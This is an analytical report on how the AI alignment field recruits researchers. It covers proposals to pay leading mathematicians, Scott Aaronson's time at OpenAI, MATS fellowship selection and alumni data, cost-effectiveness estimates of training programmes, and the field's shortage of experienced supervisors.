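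To see what the winners did with their grants, Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the chosen topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. Someone given a year's fellowship in alignment might likewise do some work on the subject and then leave it. However, Myers also found that the competitions attracted more productive scientists, whose extra output may be worth more than it costs to redirect them.

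The $4 million isn't directly comparable to Colbourn's $5 million. An NIH grant pays for research, whereas a fellow could spend Colbourn's money on anything. A biologist may also have to change their laboratory's equipment and staff, while a mathematician mostly has to learn new material. But moving from number theory to alignment is presumably a far bigger change than 30%. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratories' focus, because funders almost always want new knowledge in return. Colbourn's fellowship would come close to such a grant.

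### Scott Aaronson goes to OpenAI

The best-documented recruit is Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who mainly studies the theory of quantum computing. Readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. Aaronson recounted in *OpenAI!* that he told them it "wasn't mostly about money" for him. He wanted a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer and had an unusual angle on. He said he had a terrible record when he worked on topics because he felt he should. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. In June 2022 Aaronson announced that he would take a year's leave to work at OpenAI.

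A commenter on P.'s post remembered Aaronson naming a price of $500,000 for the year. This is compatible with Aaronson's own account, because he could need a reasonable salary without moving for the salary alone. The readers' blunt question did not offend him, and he treated it as "an amusing hypothetical", which suggests that asking about money is less risky when the person has invited the conversation.

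OpenAI also made the move easy by letting Aaronson work mostly from home in Texas and keep 30% of his time for his quantum computing centre and his students. When a reader suggested that Aaronson, at 41, was too old for AI, he answered that he would still be doing complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. This fits Myers's findings well, since Aaronson changed the application of his work much more than its methods.

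Some earlier alignment research was already close to Aaronson's own field. Paul Christiano, once his student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had brought in ideas from complexity theory, including how a weak judge can check a much stronger machine. A verifier with little computing power can sometimes become almost certain that a claim is true by asking random questions of a prover with unlimited power, even though the verifier could never have worked out the answer alone. Alignment researchers hoped that people might check powerful AI systems in a similar way, for example by having two systems debate each other. Aaronson found that they were more enthusiastic about the connection than he was.

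Aaronson had known about the AI risk community since around 2005 and had kept his distance, partly because he could not see what anyone could usefully do. GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's systems for generating text and images, changed his mind, as did early mathematical work by Christiano and others. He also admitted waiting until he could defend the subject to sceptical colleagues, and thought the best time to join a fringe topic was when one could foresee it becoming mainstream. One of Colbourn's readers saw a similar obstacle in the field as a whole, describing AI safety as more of a Bay Area social scene than a research community. Writing up ideas to academic standards would cost less than $5 million per recruit, and this reader thought it would bring in people who did not fit the scene.

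Aaronson's year at OpenAI became two, according to the World Science Festival's *Scott Aaronson*. Among other things, he worked on a watermark for machine-written text, a hidden pattern that would let software recognise it. OpenAI never used it, partly for fear of losing customers, Aaronson recalled in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*. Google DeepMind later deployed something very similar. The hire therefore produced a practical idea, though it addressed the misuse of AI more than making a system pursue its designers' intentions. Whether to adopt it was a commercial decision for OpenAI, and hiring an even more brilliant scientist would not have changed that.

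### Does mathematical genius carry over?

Yudkowsky doubted that Colbourn's fellows would do useful work even if they accepted. In a passage that Colbourn quoted in part, he called them "legible geniuses", people whose achievements outsiders can easily recognise. Such people have usually worked in fields where they find out quickly whether a result is right, and they might do much worse in alignment, where nobody can do that. He also suspected that they lacked something rare that the work required, and that they "probably do not know where the real difficulties are". Later in the passage, he conceded that very talented people had better chances if they were genuinely interested and had done the reading.

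Colbourn replied that somebody should test this, and that a young field with no settled methods needs new perspectives more than long training. He thought a week with the core readings might be enough preparation. He acknowledged that excellence might not transfer, as with Michael Jordan, who was the best basketball player in the world but could not become a top baseball player.

There is a large study of what happens when researchers move to new topics. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, calculated the size of each move, or "pivot", from the journals that a paper cites:

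pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here *a* lists how often the new paper cites each journal, and *b* lists the same for its author's work over the previous three years. The fraction measures how similar the two lists are. A pivot of 0 means the new paper cites the same mix of journals as before, and a pivot of 1 means all its journals are new to the author.

They applied this to 26 million papers published from 1970 to 2015, and counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Large pivots were even scarcer among the top 1% and the top 0.1% of papers, so outsiders did no better at producing rare breakthroughs. *Nature* published the study in 2025, according to co-author Carolyn Stein's publication list.

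Part of the gap might exist because weaker researchers move more often, so Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person. The penalty shrank, but a researcher's largest pivots were still 1.8 percentage points less likely to be hits than the rest of that person's work, where the average chance of a hit is 5%. Reputation explains only some of this, because the penalty was still about 72% as steep among papers by the same person in the same journal.

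Their best comparison for alignment is COVID-19, an urgent new problem that drew in scientists from many fields. The median pivot was 0.82 for papers on the pandemic and 0.60 for other papers in 2020, and the penalty remained severe. This counts against Colbourn's hope that the subject's newness would help outsiders. But virologists already knew much that was relevant to the pandemic, whereas alignment has less established knowledge that a newcomer would lack. Citations are also a doubtful measure of progress on alignment. A penalty of this size would not rule out hiring Tao, because an exceptional mathematician working below his usual standard could still be better than most alignment researchers.

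The choice of mathematician may also matter. One LessWrong reader preferred Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, because he had built his career on making imprecise areas of mathematics precise. The reader was confident, though, that Scholze was too busy to switch. Someone else noted in Tao's favour that he had done applied work on image processing.

### Paying for work that the buyer can't judge

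A hedge fund can tell from its profits whether its mathematicians are useful, but an alignment funder has no such measure. One researcher explained that paying people works well when there is a simple number for them to raise. Otherwise someone has to read each report, check its facts and decide whether it matters, and the field is already short of people who can do this. Yudkowsky went further and said that funders could not tell good work from bad unless he stood over their shoulders, which he did not have the stamina to do.

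Another commenter compared the problem to buying predictions. A client with $10 million can buy them from a skilled forecaster or a famous psychic, but paying the psychic more does not make the psychic's predictions better.

Colbourn wanted established alignment researchers to choose the fellows, which he thought would solve half of this problem. The other half was giving the fellows the right incentives once they had the money. He wanted them to discuss their work with a panel, but not to be supervised like junior researchers, since they would be more intelligent than their supervisors. He accepted that some would produce clever papers that missed the point. He thought alignment was urgent enough to justify tolerating a good deal of "fake" research, though this is reasonable only if somebody can eventually pick out the real research.

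One suggestion for saving reviewers' time was to let many people submit research, examine a small random sample thoroughly and pay its authors according to quality. But reviewers would still have to agree on what is good, and established researchers might well disagree with a famous recruit about the problem itself. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2023), Aaronson discussed "reform" AI alignment, his alternative to what he saw as the traditional view. Colbourn would count an independent view like this as a benefit of hiring outsiders. Yudkowsky would want to know whether it missed the real difficulties, and no neutral test could settle the matter.

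### Grants instead of salaries

Aaronson returned to alignment in 2025 with money for a planned group of students and postdoctoral researchers, who would work on theoretical computer science for alignment. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,650,000 over three years to his university, according to Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of its recommendations. Aaronson already had two doctoral students and several undergraduates working on the subject, and he wanted the group to serve as a "consulting shop" where alignment researchers could bring theoretical questions.

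The grant comes to $550,000 a year for the whole group. Colbourn's $5 million for one fellow would fund the group for about nine years. A grant of this kind also avoids several difficulties with Colbourn's plan. The funder already knew what the lead scientist could do in the field, and the scientist did not have to leave his university or give up his old subject. In the same announcement, he wrote that he was applying for other grants to continue his work on quantum complexity.

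A LessWrong reader who had once supported hiring geniuses proposed something similar on a much larger scale. The funder would recruit many doctoral students, promising research posts of three to five years to 80% of them and tenure to 80% of those. The reader argued that mathematicians who cared mainly about money would already be in finance, but that many badly want a permanent job before they are 35. As proof, the reader cited France, which pays its mathematicians poorly and still has some of the best. On these figures, 64 of every 100 students would eventually have permanent posts, so the funder would have to commit for decades. Few people who expect AGI soon would want to wait that long.

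Alignment funders might find academics easier to attract if other research money becomes scarce. In the spring of 2025, the US National Science Foundation halved the number of graduate fellowships it awarded, and Aaronson was unsure whether he could still get grants for quantum computing. Students who lose their funding may look at alignment for the first time. They would be choosing it partly for the salary, as researchers in other subjects often do, and supervisors would have to find out whether the students were interested in the problem.

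## How do training programmes bring people in, and do they work?

People usually enter alignment research through a fellowship, a few months of paid research under an experienced mentor. Student groups, courses and bootcamps prepare people for these fellowships. Few enter as Aaronson did, with a distinguished career and an offer from a company.

### From a student group to a first job

Imagine a computer science student who hears about AI risk in her second year. She joins her university's AI safety group, one of those Kairos supports. The discussions interest her enough to take an introductory course from BlueDot Impact. She can now follow the arguments but has never trained a model, so she applies to ARENA, a technical bootcamp that takes about 30 people at a time. She then wins a place at MATS, where she does her first supervised research and turns it into a workshop paper. The paper and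 her mentor's reference help her get a first job at the UK's AI Security Institute, or perhaps at Apollo Research, which grew out of MATS.

In practice, most fellows don't seem to move through a series of fellowships. One researcher examined the profiles of 647 people from nine late-stage fellowships, including MATS, and found that only 12% had done another AI safety fellowship beforehand and 11% did another afterwards. Among the 218 people from MATS, the researcher found seven links with ARENA and thirteen with SPAR, a programme of mentored research projects. The figures don't show how many had belonged to a student group or taken a short course.

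*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes for people without a place in a university laboratory or contacts at an AI company. Most require neither a doctorate nor publications in machine learning. But they usually run only once or twice a year and accept applications briefly, and by October 2026 many had closed for the winter. A newcomer who misses a deadline can easily lose six months.

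### What a fellowship offers

MATS is the best documented of the fellowships. It had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24, and about 120 fellows and 100 mentors by the summer of 2026. According to MATS, fellows do twelve weeks of research in Berkeley or London and can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, which about three-quarters of them go on to do. For most fellows, then, the programme lasts closer to a year than to twelve weeks.

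Each summer fellow received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing power, and MATS also covered housing, meals and travel. Each fellow had a mentor and a research manager. MATS shortened the next cohort to ten weeks (28 September to 4 December 2026) as part of a move to three cohorts a year. It pays these fellows $5,000 a month and gives them $8,000 a month for computing. It also added a track in biosecurity and another in founding organisations and field-building. For the winter cohort (19 January to 10 April 2027), MATS raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and the computing budget to as much as $16,000 a month for technical work.

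Anthropic's four-month fellowship pays $3,850 a week in the United States, over three times MATS's autumn rate, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. OpenAI's first fellows started on 14 September 2026 and will finish on 5 February 2027, by which time each should have produced a paper, benchmark, dataset or something similar. They can use OpenAI's models but not its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Anthropic's fellows also work mainly with open models and public interfaces. Because neither company has to trust newcomers with its secrets, both can take them on much more easily than the Singularity Institute's planned team could have.

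### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS (2026) told applicants for its summer 2026 cohort that most people needed only an hour or two to apply. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 2,210 completed applications for that cohort, compared with 1,296 for the previous one and 878 for winter 2024–25. It is one of several unsigned working analyses, dated May 2026, that look like internal documents. They are unusually candid, but some of their conclusions don't match their own tables.

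MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* starts from 2,203 people, after removing duplicates. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991. Language models then graded each remaining application against fixed criteria. For empirical research, by far the most popular track, MATS combined the grades into a single score:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

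Half of "technical execution" is machine-learning engineering, 30% is software engineering and 20% is mathematics. MATS also multiplies the grade for research skills by 1, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely an applicant's experience matches the work. For example, a hypothetical applicant with 8 out of 10 for research skills and 7 for everything else would score 7.5 with directly relevant experience, but only 5.9 with distant experience. An accomplished outsider is therefore at a disadvantage, rather like the scientists who changed topics in the study by Hill and colleagues.

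This stage eliminated more people than any other. The remaining 804 applied to particular mentors, who seriously considered 519 of them, for example by inviting them to an interview or a work test. The mentors ranked 189, and MATS offered places to 126 of those (5.7% of all applicants) and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

The mentors are volunteers, and MATS cannot make them work with someone they don't want. A MATS staff member described the mentors, rather than the fellows, as its main clients. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that mentors in interpretability tended to favour mathematics and research skills, while those working on the control and oversight of AI systems tended to favour software engineering and soft skills. A single score for everybody is therefore a compromise between these preferences.

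The same analysis tested how well the score predicted the mentors' choices. Across the whole empirical track, when an applicant whom a mentor ranked was compared with one whom nobody ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time. Chance would give 50%. Much of this was automatic, because mentors never saw most of the low scorers and so could not rank them. Among the applicants they did see, the figure was 68%.

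Predicting which fellows will do good research is harder still. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares applications from three earlier cohorts with the ratings that mentors gave the same people during the programme. Information in the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. The samples had between 55 and 67 people, all of whom had already won a place, so the comparison can't show how well MATS would have distinguished them from much weaker applicants. In an overview, MATS (2026) is particularly critical of CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. Over three cohorts, people who did well on it were more likely to get in, but their mentors rated them no higher afterwards.

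### How many people get through?

The field-builder who reviewed the hiring literature in April 2026 expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships that year. The reviewer also wrote that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, which would make them harder to enter than an Ivy League university. The acceptance rates came from the reviewer's own research, then unpublished, and the reviewer gave no source for the number of graduates.

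Low acceptance rates exaggerate how hard it is for a person to get into at least one programme, because the same people apply to several programmes and reapply after being rejected. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, said they had applied to MATS before. Some programmes also leave places empty when too few applicants meet their standard.

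The 2,000 graduates are about twice the 1,100 full-time equivalents McAleese counted in the entire field in September 2025. If 80% of the graduates stayed, the field would gain 1,600 people in one year and more than double, whereas McAleese's curves showed it growing by 20 to 30% a year. Growth may have accelerated since then, and some people are counted twice because they complete two fellowships. Even so, it seems unlikely that most programmes keep as large a share of their graduates in the field as MATS says it does.

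### What happens to the alumni

MATS's best-known figures come from a recruitment notice for its summer 2026 cohort. In it, Eric Dhan, who works in operations at MATS, wrote that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. He didn't explain how MATS calculated these numbers or what counted as working in safety. The researcher who analysed the 647 profiles also got around 80% for several fellowships combined, but used AI tools to extract the data and judged by eye who was working in the field.

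In a 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, what they had done since. Seventy-two replied (46%). Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or AI control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together they make up the 78% that MATS reported as still in the field. Independent research can mean anything from a well-funded project to a gap between jobs. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and found short grants too stressful to live on.

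Seventy-two responses at a 46% response rate imply about 157 alumni. Roughly 56 of the respondents said they were doing alignment work. The true share among all alumni would be 36% if none of the non-respondents were doing it and 90% if all of them were. It is probably below the 78% found among respondents, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer questions about it.

MATS also asked respondents what difference the programme had made. Some 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a post on LessWrong. 78% said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, which combined these two very different answers in its report. Another 10% said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. The strongest individual claim was that Apollo Research would not exist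 without MATS. Others were less sure, including one person who would probably not have gone into technical research without it and couldn't say whether that was a good thing.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, of which a later analysis used 106. The analysis gives no response rate, and the analyst warned that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to take part. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The analyst nevertheless concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skills. The employment figures are too inconsistent to use. They put 94% of the latest cohort at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company, while the accompanying text puts the share at safety organisations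 at 50 to 80% or more.

Better skills improve research, whereas a stronger CV may only help its owner get a job over an equally good candidate. A reference can still be useful to an employer, who saves time when somebody else has already tested the applicant.

Other programmes publish less. LASR Labs, a research fellowship, has told prospective applicants that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a European policy fellowship, reported 58 of 83 in an appeal for donations. BlueDot says 25% of its graduates are in "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term. Each organisation chose its own definition, so readers can't use these figures to rank the programmes. Anthropic says over 80% of its earlier fellows produced a paper or other public work, a claim Business Today repeated, but that figure measures output during the fellowship, not careers.

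### The missing comparison group

None of these figures shows what the alumni would have done without the programme. MATS picks the applicants with the best prospects, so many of them would do well anyway. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. An evaluation specialist who examined the survey thought people that motivated were the most likely to have entered alignment without the programme. This is plausible, but motivation doesn't guarantee a job in the field, and people might also be willing to come unpaid because the mentorship is hard to get elsewhere.

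In 2026 the same specialist, who was new to AI safety, audited 17 talent programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Two had published the response rate of the survey behind their claims, and one had published its full cost per outcome. The best-funded programmes tended to disclose the least. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. A MATS staff member replied that the camp had commissioned the study because it was struggling to raise money, and that Coefficient Giving had made several detailed studies of MATS without publishing them. Outsiders cannot check those studies, though they may have persuaded the funder.

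The specialist proposed using regression discontinuity. Where a programme admits everyone who scores above a certain mark, this method compares applicants just above the mark with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally able, so if a markedly higher share of the admitted group were working in AI safety eighteen months later, the difference would be mostly due to the programme. Economists have used this method to study a start-up accelerator. Programmes already have the scores, and much of the outcome data is public on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, but they would need a legal basis for using old applications in research.

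The method works only if selection near the cutoff is close to arbitrary. MATS's difficulty in predicting its mentors' ratings suggests that it is, as does a senior researcher's review of early ratings of 60 junior researchers. The average rating had hardly changed, but individual ratings had moved up or down by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and the two researchers who turned out strongest were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

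The summer 2026 MATS cohort gives an idea of how much one round could reveal. Suppose that after eighteen months 80% of the 126 people with offers work in AI safety, as do 60% of the 63 on the waiting list (the real shares are unknown). The difference is 20 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 34 points. Five cohorts of this size would narrow it to roughly 14 to 26 points, and MATS will soon run that many every two years.

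A larger sample wouldn't solve every problem. People on a waiting list may get a place when somebody else declines, apply again next time or join another fellowship. The comparison would then show the advantage of MATS over a delay or a competitor, which would help a funder choose between programmes but wouldn't show much about fellowships in general. The mentors may also have been right to prefer the people they ranked higher, who might then have done better even without MATS.

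Several field-builders had a different objection. They expect a few exceptional people to account for most of a programme's value, and a comparison around the cutoff measures the effect only on borderline applicants. An organiser of ML4Good, which runs training in AI safety, expected the best three participants in a group of fifteen to achieve more than the other twelve combined. The specialist answered that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points could be right, in which case the comparison would help MATS decide whether to admit 130 people instead of 120, but not whether to run the programme at all.

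A commenter with a background in global health wanted stronger evidence and suggested choosing at random among the best applicants for one round. The MATS staff member objected that there may be only a few years left before AGI, that volunteer mentors would not accept fellows chosen by lot, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Those are serious objections to a lottery, but as the specialist pointed out, a study of past applicants would not take up mentors' time or weaken any cohort. After the audit, ML4Good published its own impact assessment and promised to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

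MATS also argues that it aims to get talented people into AI safety sooner, so not all of them need to be there because of MATS. A near-miss comparison could test this too, by measuring how long each person took to find a first job. It is harder to establish whether the employer would otherwise have hired somebody just as good. If so, the fellowship has changed who holds the job without adding a researcher. How often this happens depends on which skills are scarce, and none of the 17 programmes had published anything on this kind of replacement.

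### What an additional researcher costs

An invented example shows how much the missing comparison can change the estimated cost of adding a researcher. Suppose a place on a fellowship costs $50,000, 80% of fellows stay in the field, and 60% would have entered it anyway. Each place then adds an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 researchers, so one additional researcher costs $50,000 ÷ 0.2 = $250,000. A programme that divided its costs by the number of alumni in the field would report $62,500 per researcher.

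Programmes usually publish only the 80% figure from these shares. Even if that figure stays the same, an additional researcher costs $125,000 if 40% of participants would have entered anyway, and $1 million if 75% would have. The confidence interval from the imaginary waiting-list study, 6 to 34 points, corresponds to costs from about $830,000 down to $147,000.

If a third of the additional researchers took jobs that equally good people would otherwise have filled, the cost per additional researcher would rise from $250,000 to $375,000. But the 60% of participants who would have entered the field anyway might enter it earlier. If each started six months sooner, a place would also yield 0.3 of a year of research. This is small beside the two years of work that 0.2 of a researcher would do over a ten-year career. If alignment research could help for only three more years, that work would shrink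 to 0.6 of a year, and the earlier starts would add half as much again.

The cost of a place is also uncertain. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* put the cost of adding one person to a MATS cohort at $20,000 to $25,000. This must be out of date or incomplete, because the stipend and computing budget came to $27,000 in the summer of 2026, before housing, meals, staff and the extension.

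Several programmes can also count the same researcher. A student who went from a university group to BlueDot, ARENA, MATS and a first job could appear in four sets of alumni statistics, and her employer might count her research as its own achievement. Each organisation would count her as a full researcher but include only its own spending, so its cost per researcher would look too low. A funder who paid for all of them would have to add up the costs and count her once.

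### The Center for AI Safety's estimates

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, commissioned the most detailed public attempt to compare such programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers events for people already working in machine learning, and a companion analysis covers programmes for students. Both measure benefits in "quality-adjusted research years". One is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them).

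For each participant, the model multiplies several quantities and adds up the result over a sixty-year career:

research years = E × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ H(t) R(t) P(t) D(t) S(t) dt

*E* converts the person's likely job into an equivalent number of scientists, and *A* is the person's ability. *H* is time spent on research, *R* is the relevance of the topic, *P* is productivity, *D* is the discount for work done later, and *S* is the probability that the person is still in AI. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

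The simplest example in the student analysis has ten undergraduates and a budget of $200,000. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, starts work in two years and continues for 58. The programme moves them from topics with no relevance to safety to adversarial robustness. Ignoring the discounts, each gains 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years, so the programme yields 11.6, or 58 per million dollars. The full models gave these results:

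| Programme | Cost | Additional research years | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days, for high-school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Undergraduate summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
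| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

Unlike the alumni surveys, these models subtract what would have happened anyway, but the modellers had to guess that figure and most of the other inputs. They consulted practitioners and the Center's staff, and admitted that most of the assumptions came second-hand after "a short moment of thought". They had not discussed the figures for Atlas with its main organisers. They presented the results as a starting point for discussion, which is the right way to treat them, because the calculation has a $5,200 social event producing more research than $9 million worth of fellowships.

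The model is very sensitive to some of the guesses. The estimate for Atlas fell from 3,100 research years to 43 once the modellers allowed for changes in productivity, people leaving AI and the lower value of later research. These adjustments reduce the estimates for high-school students most, because they need many years to become researchers. The modellers assumed that research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, mainly because early work can shape a young field. One research year today was therefore worth about six in eight years' time, roughly when a student now in the middle of a degree would finish a doctorate. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, because more advanced systems would be available to study, a year today would be worth only 0.23 of a year then. The student's future research would be worth about 26 times as much as under the modellers' assumption.

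## Which people is the field short of?

Fellowships seem to turn out more people than the field can employ, yet employers say they can't fill their posts. Interviewees for *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* described both problems in 2026. One organisation had 670 applications for one post in special projects, while other posts stayed empty for months. Both problems can exist at once because most applicants are new to the field, even if they have had long careers elsewhere, and most employers want someone who can already do the job without much help.

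Few advertised posts suit beginners. The careers charity 80,000 Hours runs a job board for work on AI risk, and its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) found relatively few posts for beginners or for very senior people. 80,000 Hours thought the figures understated demand for senior people, because employers often look for them privately. AIS Hiring Snapshot's anonymous *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 open posts, taken directly from the recruitment systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four posts, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title such as "director" or "head of". Eleven adverts gave a minimum number of years' experience, with a median of four. Eight organisations are a small sample, but a graduate with one supervised project would not have qualified for many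 of these jobs.

Employers are also slow to hire qualified people. Some said they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. One senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. CVs have become poor evidence, partly because applicants use AI to match them to the advert, and one recruiter met people who could not discuss the experience on their own CVs. Another organisation found that candidates with impressive operations backgrounds did badly in work trials, while somebody with a less obvious background did very well. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 applicants per round who looked ready for the next stage, and needed a better way to choose between them.

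Of the 25 people interviewed, 18 were experienced professionals trying to enter the field, and most had come forward after an earlier article on the subject. They are probably more frustrated than the average applicant.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

In early 2024, MATS interviewed 31 researchers, managers, funders and others about the people they needed, to check the common claim that the field was mainly short of research leaders. It found the claim only partly true, and divided people into three types to describe what employers wanted instead.

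A Connector starts new lines of research, usually by linking theories about advanced AI to experiments on existing systems. MATS gave Paul Christiano as an example. An Iterator runs experiments within an existing line of research and quickly uses each result to choose the next one. An Amplifier understands the research but is most useful as a manager or communicator. Many experienced people are a mixture of these types.

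The safety teams at AI companies had long backlogs of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators to run them. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators, because a Connector had usually founded them to pursue an idea and did not need someone else with different ideas. As these organisations approached 20 staff, they began to need Amplifiers. Few employers wanted another Connector unless the person had an excellent record, although many applicants to MATS hoped to become one. A typical request was for 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

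One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a serious problem with the method, because a new line of research often needs a new organisation, and MATS could not interview employers that did not exist yet.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that managers were the most important people their team was trying to hire. A MATS staff member replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more researchers. A team may therefore need far fewer managers than Iterators but be unable to grow until it finds a manager. The number of people employers want in each role is a poor guide to which hire would help most.

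MATS decided to favour Iterators in its selection, while trying not to exclude the other types. Iterators were easier to recognise from their past work and could contribute sooner. A good Connector needs a long time to study and argue with experienced people, and it is hard to tell in advance who will become one. Organisations could find Amplifiers in other industries, but too few were arriving.

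### Too few supervisors

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS concluded that technical organisations were mainly short of experienced people who could supervise others.

Each experienced researcher can guide only a few juniors before the guidance gets worse. Once its senior staff have no time left, an organisation can hire only people who need little supervision, even if it has money for more salaries. But juniors learn to work independently partly by doing research under supervision, and those who aren't hired can't easily get this experience. Fewer of them later become supervisors, so the shortage continues.

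It also affects how employers choose. They trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a reference from a colleague whose standards they know, more than degrees, interviews or even publications. A fellowship lets them observe someone over a long period and provides a mentor's reference. MATS has an interest in this conclusion because it asks funders to pay for such fellowships, but the conclusion fits the caution that other interviewers found.

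Some large organisations had enough senior staff to supervise new hires but could not get permission to add posts. AI companies also distinguish between researchers who test safety methods and engineers who build those methods into products without making the products worse at other tasks. They tend to fill the engineering posts from their existing staff, so an outside fellow has little chance of getting one, however many supervisors there are.

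The people Teichman interviewed suggested six remedies:

- Observe candidates for longer than a three-month fellowship before hiring them.
- Run four-week work trials, which would produce less research but test four to five times as many people.
- Have mentors write standard references covering research taste, speed, communication and independence.
- Let fellows practise on large shared codebases like those at AI companies.
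- Place policy fellows directly in congressional offices, government agencies or think tanks.
- Teach researchers more about the wider field, including forecasting and the economics of computing.

Most of these would help employers choose people or reduce the guidance juniors need, but none would directly add a supervisor. Longer observation and four-week trials also conflict, since employers want both to know more about each candidate and to see more candidates. Replacing a twelve-week project with four-week trials would triple the number of people tested, so the rest of the claimed increase would have to come from testing more people at once, and somebody would have to supervise them. Standard references look like the easiest remedy, because mentors already know the fellows and would only have to write down their opinions in a comparable form.

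An interviewee for *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* suggested copying the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government scheme. Graduates of any subject took one national test of writing, analysis and communication. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency and had two paid years to see whether the work suited them. AI safety organisations would first have to agree on a test, but they could then stop testing the same people separately. If 50 serious candidates each spend four hours applying for one post, the 49 who don't get it have spent 196 hours in total.

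MATS Research described its study as impressions from interviews rather than a quantitative survey. It chose the organisations itself and did relatively few interviews about policy. Nobody measured how much time supervisors had, or how much worse their guidance became with each additional junior. When a reader asked whether the 2024 predictions had come true, the author replied that MATS had not formally checked. The mechanism is still plausible because people in different kinds of organisation described it, and several of them were supervisors themselves.

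### What more supervisors would change

Supervision matters because it limits how many juniors the field can take on, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 supervisors can each guide four juniors, which gives 400 places. If 2,000 people finish fellowships and all need a place, 1,600 of them won't get one.

| Invented case | Supervisors | Places | Graduates | Graduates without a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
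| Starting point | 100 | 400 | 2,000 | 1,600 (80%) |
| Twice as many supervisors | 200 | 800 | 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) |
| Twice as many fellowships | 100 | 400 | 4,000 | 3,600 (90%) |
| Twice as many of both | 200 | 800 | 4,000 | 3,200 (80%) |
| Five juniors per supervisor | 100 | 500 | 2,000 | 1,500 (75%) |

Doubling the number of supervisors would create 400 more places, while doubling the fellowships would create none and leave another 2,000 people without a place. With more fellowships, employers would have more graduates to choose from, but MATS's trouble predicting which fellows would do well suggests that employers would not always choose the best.

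More fellowships could reduce the number of places, because MATS needs nearly as many mentors as fellows, and most mentors have research teams or projects of their own. If each of the 100 imaginary supervisors supervised one fewer junior in order to mentor fellows, the number of places would fall from 400 to 300.

The example assumes every place is free when the graduates arrive. If juniors need two years of guidance, only about 200 places open each year, and nine in ten of the 2,000 graduates miss out. But some juniors become supervisors. If a quarter of the original 400 could supervise after three years and nobody left, the number of supervisors would double. Filling the existing places with people likely to become good supervisors may therefore do more for the field than training more applicants.

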